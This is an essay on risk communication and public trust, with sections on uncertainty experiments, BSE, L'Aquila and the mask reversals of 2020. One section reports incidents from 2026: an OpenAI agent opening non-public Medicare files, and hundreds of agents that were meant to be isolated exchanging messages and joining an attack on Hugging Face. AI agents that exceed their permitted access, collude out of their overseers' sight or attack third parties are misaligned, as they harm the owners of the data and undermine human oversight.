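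Warnings meant to change behaviour work best when the same action is right for nearly everyone, as with sheltering from a tornado, but they work badly for radon, where the right action depends on a household's own reading. People who have learned only that radon is deadly may pay for repairs they don't need, or feel safe after a test without checking what the result means. They need to be able to tell a low reading from a high one, which they don't learn from a campaign that only frightens them into testing.

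## Experiments on whether openness raises or lowers trust

An agency may also leave numbers out of a warning to protect its reputation. It may fear that people will think it incompetent if it admits that a vaccine has side effects or that an estimate could be badly wrong. Other agencies publish their doubts because they expect this to increase trust. Researchers have tested both expectations, mostly by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text and asking how much they trust the text and its author.

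### Why trust may be easier to lose than to gain

The American psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from college students who read 45 items of invented news about a nuclear power plant and said how far each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated each item as if it were the only news they had, according to Slovic's (1998) data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*.

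Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Students said their trust would fall sharply if officials had covered up a safety problem, but a year without reported problems would hardly raise it. The good news that raised trust most was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down. That is a change in who controls the plant, which an agency can't make just by communicating better.

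Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. A leak is a distinct event that newspapers report, while a reactor's routine safe operation goes unreported. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Once people distrust a plant's managers, they may stop listening to them and so never learn that the plant has improved.

*The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) reviews two rival explanations for the survey's results, which Mathew White and colleagues proposed in 2003. One is that the bad items, such as a cover-up, were more extreme than the good ones, such as a quiet year, which people expect of a power plant anyway. The other is that people accept news that confirms what they already think, and many of the students may have already disliked nuclear power.

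In 2002 George Cvetkovich and colleagues published two surveys about the nuclear and food industries that support the idea that existing views affect trust. After both good and bad news, people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did. Distrust can therefore persist after good news, and existing trust may also survive some bad news.

Even if Slovic is right, the asymmetry doesn't settle whether agencies should be open. Admitting a fault is bad news, and an agency that does so might lose trust that years of good work can't restore. But a cover-up was among the most damaging items on his list, so the asymmetry is also a reason not to hide the fault.

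### Numerical ranges and verbal hedges

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting that a figure is uncertain affects people's trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, then a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the estimate was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers asked how reliable and trustworthy the number was and, separately, how trustworthy the writers of the report were.

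On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the writers was about 4.6 with or without the range, but 4.2 with the hedge. The next table pools the four online experiments and compares each format with a version that didn't mention uncertainty.

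| What people judged | Effect of verbal hedge (d) | Effect of numerical range (d) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number. This isn't a failure of communication, because people have good reason to rely less on a number they know is uncertain. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, which is what agencies usually worry about.

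The hedge may have done worse because it put no limit on the error, whereas the range showed that the unemployment estimate could be out by about 5% either way. But readers don't seem to have paid much attention to the width of the range. In the second experiment, halving or doubling it made no detectable difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. In the third, a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 came with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, so the true fall could have been much smaller, but trust in the figure hardly changed.

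This helps an agency that wants to be open without losing trust, but it is less helpful to one that wants to inform people, because readers may notice a range without working out what it means for the claim in the headline. People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than people who read the bare number, so the word "estimated" probably preserved trust only because it conveyed no uncertainty. Trust in the number fell when the researchers wrote the same range as "±99,000" or left out the central estimate.

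In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real news story answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Some had read that the true rate lay between 3.7% and 4.1%. Reading this range did not change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians, whom they already rated above 5 out of 7. The readers had volunteered for the survey, and people who distrust the BBC or official statistics may have been less likely to take part. Still, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results with 10,519 people and figures about COVID-19 in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source.

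An average effect near zero could hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies by Branden Johnson, some of them with Slovic, on presenting environmental health risks as ranges. Across the studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An agency might accept that result unless the suspicious minority are the people it most needs to reach.

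Trust also depends on who points out the uncertainty. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a 2022 article by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke. Scientists seemed more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty of their own research, but participants trusted a study less when outside scientists pointed it out. Koetke (2024) reports that people trusted scientists and believed their research more when the scientists were described as intellectually humble. A scientist who expects critics to find a weakness therefore has some reason to mention it first.

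Speakers can also exaggerate uncertainty. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a web page stating that vaccines don't cause autism with one that emphasises uncertainty about a link, although the scientific consensus is that there is none. In an experiment, 2,989 American adults read the old page, the new page or no such statement, according to BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine. The new page made people think vaccines were less safe, according to *Words matter*, CIDRAP's report on the experiment. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports that this kind of framing also lowered people's intention to vaccinate. The result suggests that expressions of doubt can influence people whether or not the doubt is justified. It is a poor argument against admitting real uncertainty, since the new page misrepresented the evidence.

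### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

A range around an unemployment figure gives readers no reason to change their plans, but news of a side effect might. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied this harder case in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, using preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with open ones that disclosed either its positive or negative features.

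Openness about negative features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust, increased belief in conspiracy theories and did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* adds that openness about neutral and positive facts increased support for vaccination. It also claims that vague reassurance reduced acceptance, but Petersen and colleagues say in their own summary only that it failed to increase acceptance.

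Disclosing a side effect can lower acceptance while raising trust. It gives people a new reason to hesitate, but it also shows them the authorities speaking against their own interest, which makes the authorities more believable. Michael Bang Petersen argues that this kind of hesitation rests on reasons, so a doctor can still respond to it. A doctor would find it harder to answer someone who hesitates because she thinks the authorities are hiding something, since she may suspect the doctor too.

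These experiments give the clearest evidence of a conflict between changing behaviour and earning trust. Officials who judged a vaccination campaign only by the number of injections would consider the open message a failure. But the vague message served neither aim, so officials who are vague about bad news to protect uptake may lose trust without increasing vaccination.

The effect of openness presumably depends on what there is to disclose. In an experiment with 2,097 British participants, Cambridge researchers found that detailed information about COVID-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, made no significant difference to people's intentions to get vaccinated. Disclosure would probably reduce intentions more if a vaccine had a small benefit or a frightening side effect.

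### Balanced and persuasive messages

Blastland and colleagues recommend informing people without trying to persuade them. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested all five of the Blastland group's rules together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. They took two official British texts, one encouraging COVID-19 vaccination and the other arguing for a new nuclear power station, and wrote balanced versions that followed the rules, for example by giving drawbacks as well as benefits.

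The vaccine experiment took place in April 2021 among unvaccinated adults under 50, 1,959 of whom read one of these two versions. The nuclear experiment had 1,034 participants. Both experiments measured trust in whoever had produced the information and trust in the information itself, calculated as the average of ratings for trustworthiness, reliability and accuracy. The messages didn't name a source, so participants were judging an unknown author rather than the National Health Service or the government.

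| Topic | Average rating, out of 7 | Persuasive | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Trust in the information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines | Trust in its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power | Trust in the information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power | Trust in its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines could be due to chance. Those for nuclear power are unlikely to be, but they are small, with effect sizes of about 0.2.

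People's prior attitudes help to explain why the results differed between the two topics. In both experiments, people with negative views of the vaccine or of nuclear power trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one, while people with positive views mostly trusted the two about equally. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already thought the vaccines safe and effective, so there were few sceptics to raise average trust in the balanced message. Opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided. About 14% of the vaccine participants had such favourable views that they would probably have trusted the persuasive message slightly more.

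Sceptics also argued less in their heads with the balanced messages, and the one about vaccines made them less angry. But the persuasive texts only argued in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, so the experiments can't show whether a persuasive text against either would lose supporters' trust in the same way.

Readers of the persuasive nuclear text were more supportive of a new power station than readers of the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues didn't include a group that read neither text, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. A minister who mainly wants the power station built would still choose the persuasive text, while one who wants opponents to believe official information would choose the balanced one. The vaccine texts posed no such dilemma, because people were equally willing to have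 the vaccine after reading either version.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) also examined prior beliefs in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They predicted that admitting uncertainty lowers trust more when the evidence agrees with what a reader already believes. For example, someone who is sure that a policy works may be annoyed by a caveat about a study that supports her view, but welcome the same caveat about a study that doesn't.

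Van der Bles and colleagues had tested whether attitudes to immigration changed how people responded to uncertainty in their fourth experiment, which used a figure for net migration from the European Union to Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure and the civil servants less, but uncertainty affected them in the same way as everyone else. The two findings may be compatible, because a net figure of 101,000 migrants doesn't clearly support or contradict a general dislike of immigration. The experiment may therefore not have tested what happens when evidence contradicts people's beliefs.

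### Shared values and past performance

In most of these experiments, people judged a source after reading a page or less. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish two bases for such a judgement, confidence and a narrower sense of trust. People trust someone who seems to share their values and therefore to want what they want. They have confidence in someone whose past performance suggests that things will go as expected. A customer who believes that her water company cares only about profit may not trust it in this sense, but may still have enough confidence to drink from the tap every day because the water has never made her ill.

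Renn and Levine, in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, similarly describe confidence as the result of trusting a source for a long time without disappointment. If they are right, a single message should usually do little to change it. Someone who has drunk clean tap water for twenty years has more than 7,000 days of evidence, and one leaflet adds hardly anything to that. If the water has made her ill, a better leaflet can't remove that evidence. A message can raise confidence by telling people about a good record they didn't know about, but only if the company has one.

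Readers can learn more about a writer's values from a message, because they can see what the writer chose to admit. Petersen and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since an authority that volunteers a drawback seems to care about more than its vaccination figures. But the result doesn't prove it, because people don't always judge competence and values separately. On the BBC website, readers' ratings of the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness were closely correlated (r = 0.80).

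Values also affect how people interpret a record. Residents who think a plant's managers share their aims may see a small leak as bad luck, while other residents may see it as proof of carelessness. This could explain why, in the surveys by Cvetkovich and colleagues, people's initial trust still mattered after they had heard the same news. Shared values can also raise expectations. Renn and Levine report that people initially trust institutions more if they seem to serve the public good, such as public health or the environment, and tend to be more disappointed when those institutions perform badly.

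Someone with an obvious interest in the outcome can still keep people's trust. Renn and Levine conclude that treating opposing arguments fairly can partly make up for a lack of neutrality. They add that speakers who say openly what they want people to believe are usually more convincing than those who don't, because audiences suspect the latter of a hidden agenda. Much of this research was done on students in laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s, so it may not apply to a bitter public dispute today. Kerr and colleagues point out that nobody in their experiments read a message that combined full evidence with an open recommendation. Such a message would be worth testing, since many communicators want to include both.

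### When a confident forecast fails

Most of these experiments measure the effect of openness before anyone knows whether the speaker was right. In an experiment published in 2022 by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, 328 British adults read a government representative's announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Some read a confident version and the others read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then received information that conflicted with the announcement.

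Trust in the government and intention to have the vaccine both fell further, by the same amount (d = 0.34), among people who had read the confident version. The margin of error is wide (0.12 to 0.56) but excludes zero. New information that would make a confident speaker look wrong may fall within the range that a more cautious speaker has already described.

A speaker who cares only about being trusted could compare the costs like this:

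admitting uncertainty preserves more trust on average if p × L > c

Here c is the trust lost at once by admitting uncertainty, p is the chance that the confident claim turns out wrong, and L is the extra trust that a confident speaker then loses. If c is 0.1 points on a seven-point scale and L is 0.5, admitting uncertainty preserves more trust on average whenever p is above 20%. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range barely reduces trust in the source, so the threshold for ranges would be much lower. But an official who expects to leave office before the claim is proved wrong may ignore L, because a successor would face the distrust.

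The calculation needs realistic values for L, which short experiments can't supply. Batteux and colleagues' participants saw the contradiction soon after the announcement, when they could easily remember how confident it had been. In a real epidemic, months may pass and people may hear hundreds of other messages before the contradiction appears. By then they might have forgotten the original claim, or the government's opponents might have kept reminding them of it.

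Petersen says that openness "ensures long-term trust", but he is predicting this from people's reactions to a message, and he and his colleagues didn't track trust over time. Joi (2026), in *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, describes a much larger study that tracked the vaccine attitudes of 1.1 million people and whether they eventually had the vaccine. Many who had hesitated because it was new, or because they doubted its safety or effectiveness, chose to have it as evidence accumulated. So a fall in acceptance after an honest message may not be permanent. But the study compared people's attitudes with their later behaviour, so it can't show how much open communication contributed to the change.

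People's own accounts of why they lost trust are weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of these thought important information had been missing. The missing information may have made them more sceptical, or it may have been a respectable explanation for doubts they already had. When asked to rank messages, participants judged one that gave the vaccine's benefits and harms in absolute numbers no more trustworthy than one that gave only the relative benefit.

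## Public crises in which the aims collided

When officials have reassured a whole country for years and turned out to be wrong, judges and investigators have sometimes collected the minutes, letters and testimony afterwards. These records can show how a conflict between aims arises inside an institution, including what officials knew, what they feared and how a cautious finding became a confident statement. The effect of a different message is unknown, because nobody sent one and nobody can run such a crisis as an experiment. The claim that a franker government would have kept the public's trust is therefore a guess, though it may be a good one.

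### British beef and BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. Vets identified it in Britain in 1986, and it spread because farmers were feeding cattle the processed remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. People had eaten sheep with scrapie, a related disease, for more than two centuries without apparent harm. In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reasoned that BSE would probably behave like scrapie. It called the risk to people remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong.

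Southwood's group had no human cases from which to estimate a probability, although "remote" sounds like a low one. The Defra Science Advisory Council lists the family of diseases that includes BSE as an example of ignorance, where experts know neither the possible outcomes nor how likely they are. It contrasts such risks with flooding, which experts have observed many times.

The government acted more cautiously than it spoke. In 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food, in case Southwood's group was wrong. But ministers kept telling people that beef was safe. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in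 Britain.

The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, found in its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) that the government did not lie and that the agriculture ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Officials believed that the risk was remote, and were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

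Of the four aims, officials put influencing people's behaviour and keeping their confidence ahead of informing them. They probably didn't see this as a choice, because to someone who is sure that beef is safe, keeping shoppers calm and informing them look like the same task.

The BSE Inquiry identifies two omissions in how officials reassured the public about beef. Officials didn't hide the growing evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie, but they never told the public that the disease now seemed more likely to infect people. Some of their statements that beef was safe also failed to mention that, by the government's own reasoning, this was true only if slaughterhouses removed the banned offal. Those statements gave people the impression that they couldn't catch BSE at all.

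The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. The inquiry found that nobody told the people enforcing the precautions that BSE might endanger humans, and that the widespread belief that it posed no such danger affected how rigorously the precautions were applied. Slaughterhouse workers who thought the disease harmed only cows would have had little reason to worry about scraps of spinal cord. In 1995 government inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

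Sales figures show roughly how shoppers reacted to the 1996 announcement. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, beef consumption in the four weeks to 7 April was 20% lower than a year earlier. That period began before the announcement, so the figure probably understates the first reaction. The drop reached 27% in the four weeks to 2 June and was 24% by the end of June. Hansard for October 1996 records household purchases of 15,893 tonnes in four weeks of September, about 19% less than in the last four weeks surveyed before the announcement. The Independent reported later industry figures showing that sales had recovered.

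So even after learning that beef had probably infected people with a fatal disease, British households kept buying most of the beef they had bought before. Farmers still suffered badly, partly because the European Union banned British beef exports. But the figures cast doubt on the fear that a milder warning years earlier would have made the public give up beef.

The effect on trust is harder to measure, because few researchers had asked people about it beforehand. Smith, in *How now, mad‐cow?*, describes a survey of meat consumers in central Scotland that happened to be under way just before the news broke. Researchers questioned 50 of them again within three days of the announcement, and their trust in sources of information seemed to have fallen. This is a before-and-after comparison, but it covers very few people in the most alarming week of the affair.

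Later surveys show whom people distrusted, but not how far BSE caused that distrust. ARK (1998) asked people in Northern Ireland whose statement about BSE they would have most confidence in. 43% chose a university scientist, 18% a meat industry scientist and only 7% a government scientist. People could pick just one, so the other 93% didn't necessarily distrust government scientists, but more than twice as many chose the meat industry scientist, despite the industry's commercial interest.

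Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) reports a poll in which most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate. This resembles the gap between confidence and trust that Earle and Siegrist describe. A government that looked only at beef sales would have missed the distrust. The distrust does not seem to have spread to science as a whole. Ipsos found that the share of people who trusted scientists did not fall over six years, although most people did not trust scientists who worked for government or industry.

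Trust in food recovered too. *Recuperating from BSE* examines how Britain went from Europe's worst crisis of trust in food to the highest reported trust in its safety, and what part shops, consumers and the new Food Standards Agency played. The agency took over food safety in 2000 from a ministry that also had to promote farming. In Slovic's survey about a nuclear plant, the good news that raised trust most was also a change in who held power over the plant. But many things changed in Britain during the recovery, so nobody can say how much of it came from the agency.

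### The earthquake at L'Aquila

British officials reassured people for years, but in L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, the statements that mattered most were made over about a day. Small tremors had shaken the area since January 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon. Geologists rejected his method, but his warnings left residents confused and increasingly alarmed, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

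On 30 March a tremor reached magnitude 4.1. Physics World reports that Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, responded by ordering a meeting of the government's Major Risks Committee for the next day. In a phone call to a regional official, which the police happened to be recording, he said he was sending the experts to reassure people and silence the alarmists, and described the meeting as a media operation. He had therefore decided to calm people before the experts had assessed the risk.

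European Physical Society's *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) lists four members of the committee, two other experts and Civil Protection officials as present at the meeting. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists there clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake. But in a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the public that there was "no danger". His reason, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, was that the small shocks were supposedly relieving the pressure.

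That explanation was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. The energy an earthquake releases rises about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude, so it would take roughly 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as this one did.

The scientists could still have said truthfully that a major earthquake was improbable. In 2011 the journalist Stephen Hall reported in *Nature* that, in three other earthquake zones in Italy, a major shock had followed a medium-sized one within days about 2% of the time. If the same figure applied to L'Aquila, there was a 98% chance that no major shock would follow. But a family in an old stone house might reasonably spend a few nights in the car to avoid a 2% chance of the house collapsing on them. AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) quotes the writer David Wolman,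 who thought that many people hear "improbable" as a promise that the event won't happen.

The main question at the trial was whether the reassurance had caused any deaths. Victims' relatives said it had persuaded people to stay indoors. Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist who testified for the prosecution, argued that it had led people to abandon a local custom of going outside after a tremor. Two noticeable tremors shook the city in the hours before the earthquake, and some families who would once have gone outside went back to bed.

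This testimony is plausible and may well be right for particular families. It can't show how many people changed their behaviour, because witnesses at a trial about deaths speak mostly about people who stayed indoors and died. A researcher would also need to know how many residents heard the reassurance and went out anyway, and how many never heard it and stayed indoors. It is also unclear whether a franker statement would have saved most of the victims. The earthquake came six nights after the meeting, and some people sleeping in their cars might have gone home by then.

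In 2012 a judge convicted six experts and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to AFP, the judge accepted the prosecution's claim that they had offered "disastrous reassurance". In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from the national institute for geophysics (INGV), reports that Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015. INGV was not neutral, because some of the defendants had worked for it.

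People can inform a city badly without committing a crime, so the acquittals don't mean that the experts communicated well. The case also showed that nobody had clear responsibility for telling residents that a major earthquake was unlikely but possible. The experts could regard public statements as the department's job, while De Bernardinis could say that he was only repeating what scientists had told him.

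After the appeal, INGV's president declared that the credibility of Italian science "has been restored", but the acquittal didn't show whether the residents of L'Aquila trusted seismologists again. Officials did behave differently after the L'Aquila earthquake. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, they warned people that more shocks might follow. Thousands spent the night outdoors, and no major earthquake came. Such a warning may be worth one cold night, but people who receive several with no disaster afterwards may stop listening, as some had in Joplin.

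### Face masks in 2020

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, officials knew that hospitals might run out of masks but were much less sure whether masks would protect the public. The few trials outside hospitals had mostly dealt with influenza and had found no clear benefit, and scientists didn't yet know how often people without symptoms spread the new virus.

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, and that a shortage would endanger health workers. Many readers wondered why nurses needed something that didn't work. The message left out a partial answer, which is that nurses spend hours close to infected patients and learn to fit their masks properly. It combined an uncertain scientific claim with a request to save supplies, and stated the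 claim more firmly than the evidence justified so that people would follow the request.

On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public, citing new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. It still asked people to leave medical masks for health workers. WHO waited until 5 June to advise governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely. That month Anthony Fauci, the best-known scientist advising the White House, said the earlier advice had partly reflected worry about shortages.

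The reversal was therefore partly an ordinary response to evidence, and it also revealed a purpose that the original message had obscured. Scientists can revise a finding without having been insincere before, but people who learn that officials shaded the facts to influence them may reasonably distrust the next announcement. This is close to Moore's objection that well-leading fails once the speaker admits to it.

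Many people followed the new advice despite the reversal. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who had worn a mask outside their home rose from about four in ten to about six in ten within a couple of weeks in April. The table shows what happened to trust, as measured in surveys by the Pew Research Center and the health research organisation KFF.

| | 2019 | April 2020 | September or November 2020 | December 2021 |
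|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great deal of confidence in medical scientists (Pew) | 35% | 43% | 40% | 29% |
| Trust the CDC for information about the virus (KFF) | Not asked | 83% | 67% | Not asked |

Both April surveys took place after the CDC had changed its advice on masks. Confidence in medical scientists was then higher than in 2019, so the reversal had not caused an immediate collapse, although confidence might have risen further without it. Trust in the CDC fell by 16 points over the next five months. During those months the president publicly contradicted the agency's scientists, the CDC changed its guidance on testing under political pressure, and opinion split along party lines. The surveys can't separate the effect of the mask reversal from the effects of these other events.

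In February 2022, Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues asked 4,208 American adults why they did or didn't trust public health agencies. Those with less trust mostly said that political influence had shaped the recommendations or that the recommendations were inconsistent. The mask reversal was a well-known inconsistency, but not the only one by then. In an experiment by Batteux and colleagues, confident announcements lost more trust than less confident ones once contradicted. The reversal therefore probably reduced trust, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

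An official could have said that masks might help a little, that nurses needed them far more, and that people should use a scarf until supplies improved. This would have been honest and just as short. But it might also have led people to buy masks, since even a small benefit is worth a few dollars to a frightened person. Officials would then have had to ration masks or rely on people to hold back out of goodwill, and no survey shows how many would have done so.

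### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide how to tell outsiders about harm from its own systems. In June one of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In October it admitted that it had responded poorly.

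OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. The delay matters because telling the owner of the files is closer to an emergency warning than to a public report. The government needed to know which files the agent had opened, and when, before it could close the gap or warn anyone affected. OpenAI could have supplied those facts before it understood why the agent had opened the files.

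OpenAI was much more open about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

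People could compare the company's account with someone else's, and neither was flattering. This gave them some of the evidence that O'Neill thinks people need to judge whether an institution deserves their trust. An outside investigator who depends on a company's cooperation may still see less than a prosecutor who can demand its records.

The contrast doesn't prove that OpenAI is open whenever it has a free choice, because it couldn't have kept the attack itself secret. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI also wasn't simply quick in one case and slow in the other, since its technical report came 37 days after it had identified its agents, and the delay in the Medicare case may have been just as long. But five weeks is a reasonable time to spend on a detailed analysis and a long time to leave a government unaware that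 somebody has opened its files.

There seems to be no survey of opinion about OpenAI from shortly before and after either disclosure, so the effect on public trust is unknown. General polls about AI companies can't isolate that effect, because several incidents became public within a few months. The reason for the delay is also uncertain. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation, checking its facts or acting without a clear plan, and the dates are consistent with all three. In L'Aquila, what the man in charge had wanted became known only through a recorded telephone call.

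## Studies of public participation in disputes over risk

In these crises, officials and executives decided among themselves what to tell people. But when a government wants to bury nuclear waste or a company wants to treat chemicals near a town, residents often hear about the plan in advance and may be able to block it. The government or company then needs their consent, or at least their tolerance.

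The United States government wanted to store nuclear waste permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. MacGregor (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations*, reports that the project had stalled even though experts strongly agreed that they could solve the technical problems. Nevadans feared what the project would do to their state's economy and society, and its promoters had shown little regard for residents' views.

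### Disagreements about facts, values and who bears the harm

People who argue about a nuclear waste store may disagree about facts, such as how soon water could reach the containers. They may also disagree about values, such as how much people today should pay to protect people living 10,000 years from now. And they may disagree about who should bear the harm. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, so a resident could accept every number in the government's safety report and still ask why the waste should come to her state.

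A better report can't tell people how much to care about the distant future, and it doesn't always settle the facts either. MacGregor and two colleagues tested a 16-page brochure on the electromagnetic fields from power lines and household appliances. The brochure said that scientists could draw no firm conclusions about health effects. Readers still became highly alert to a range of illnesses, including some, such as chronic depression, for which the brochure said there was no evidence. They seemed to reason that the fields disturb the body's electrical activity, much as a light dimmer interferes with a radio.

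IRGC's 2005 white paper matches the type of discussion to whatever makes a risk hard to deal with.

| Source of difficulty | Who should take part | What they should work out |
|---|---|---|
| None: the risk is simple and well understood | Agency staff and the people directly affected | The most efficient way to make the risk acceptable |
| Complexity: causes and effects are hard to trace | Experts from different fields | The best estimate of the risk |
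| Uncertainty: the evidence is too weak for a reliable estimate | Experts, officials and the main interest groups | How much precaution to take |
| Ambiguity: people read the evidence differently or hold different values | The wider public as well | What matters and what they can all accept |

The scheme saves effort because technical questions, such as how often a valve fails, don't need a citizens' jury. It also explains why a panel of engineers can't settle a dispute about future generations. But most disputes belong in several rows at once, and somebody has to decide which row comes first. An agency that prefers to deal with experts can call a dispute about values "complex" and leave the public out.

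Disputes over who bears the harm also fit the scheme poorly. IRGC would treat them as ambiguity, but two neighbours with the same values and risk estimates may still disagree about an incinerator because the lorries will pass only one of their houses. Discussing their values won't help much, but a different route or compensation might.

### Science literacy and division over climate change

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the common explanation that public ignorance of science causes the dispute over climate change. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They measured science literacy with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and used 14 word problems to measure skill with numbers. They also asked about values,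 to distinguish "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike interference with business, from "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action.

People who knew more science were very slightly less worried (r = −0.05), whereas they should have been more worried if ignorance were the problem. Values mattered far more: egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Higher scores on science and numeracy went with slightly more concern among the egalitarians (r = 0.08) and slightly less among the individualists (r = −0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among people best equipped to understand the evidence. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

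Kahan and colleagues offer a provisional explanation. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends, while his opinion has almost no effect on the climate, so it is in his interest to agree with his coworkers. Understanding science well helps him find reasons to do so. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist quoted in Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, thinks that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to prepare better counterarguments.

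A correlation of −0.12 means that science and number skills accounted for between 1% and 2% of the differences in concern among hierarchical individualists, so they only slightly widened a gap that was already large. Kahan and colleagues compared people who already knew different amounts, so their study can't show what teaching people more would do.

In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff examined a large American survey and found that better-educated and more scientifically literate people were more divided along political or religious lines over climate change, evolution and stem cell research. They found little sign of this pattern for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. This suggests that more knowledgeable people are more divided mainly on topics where political or religious groups have already taken sides.

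Later studies have supported the explanation less than the pattern. In a related experiment, Kahan's team reported that people who are good with numbers are more likely to misread data that contradict their politics. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) and Michael Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with large samples and did not find that numerical skill made people more biased.

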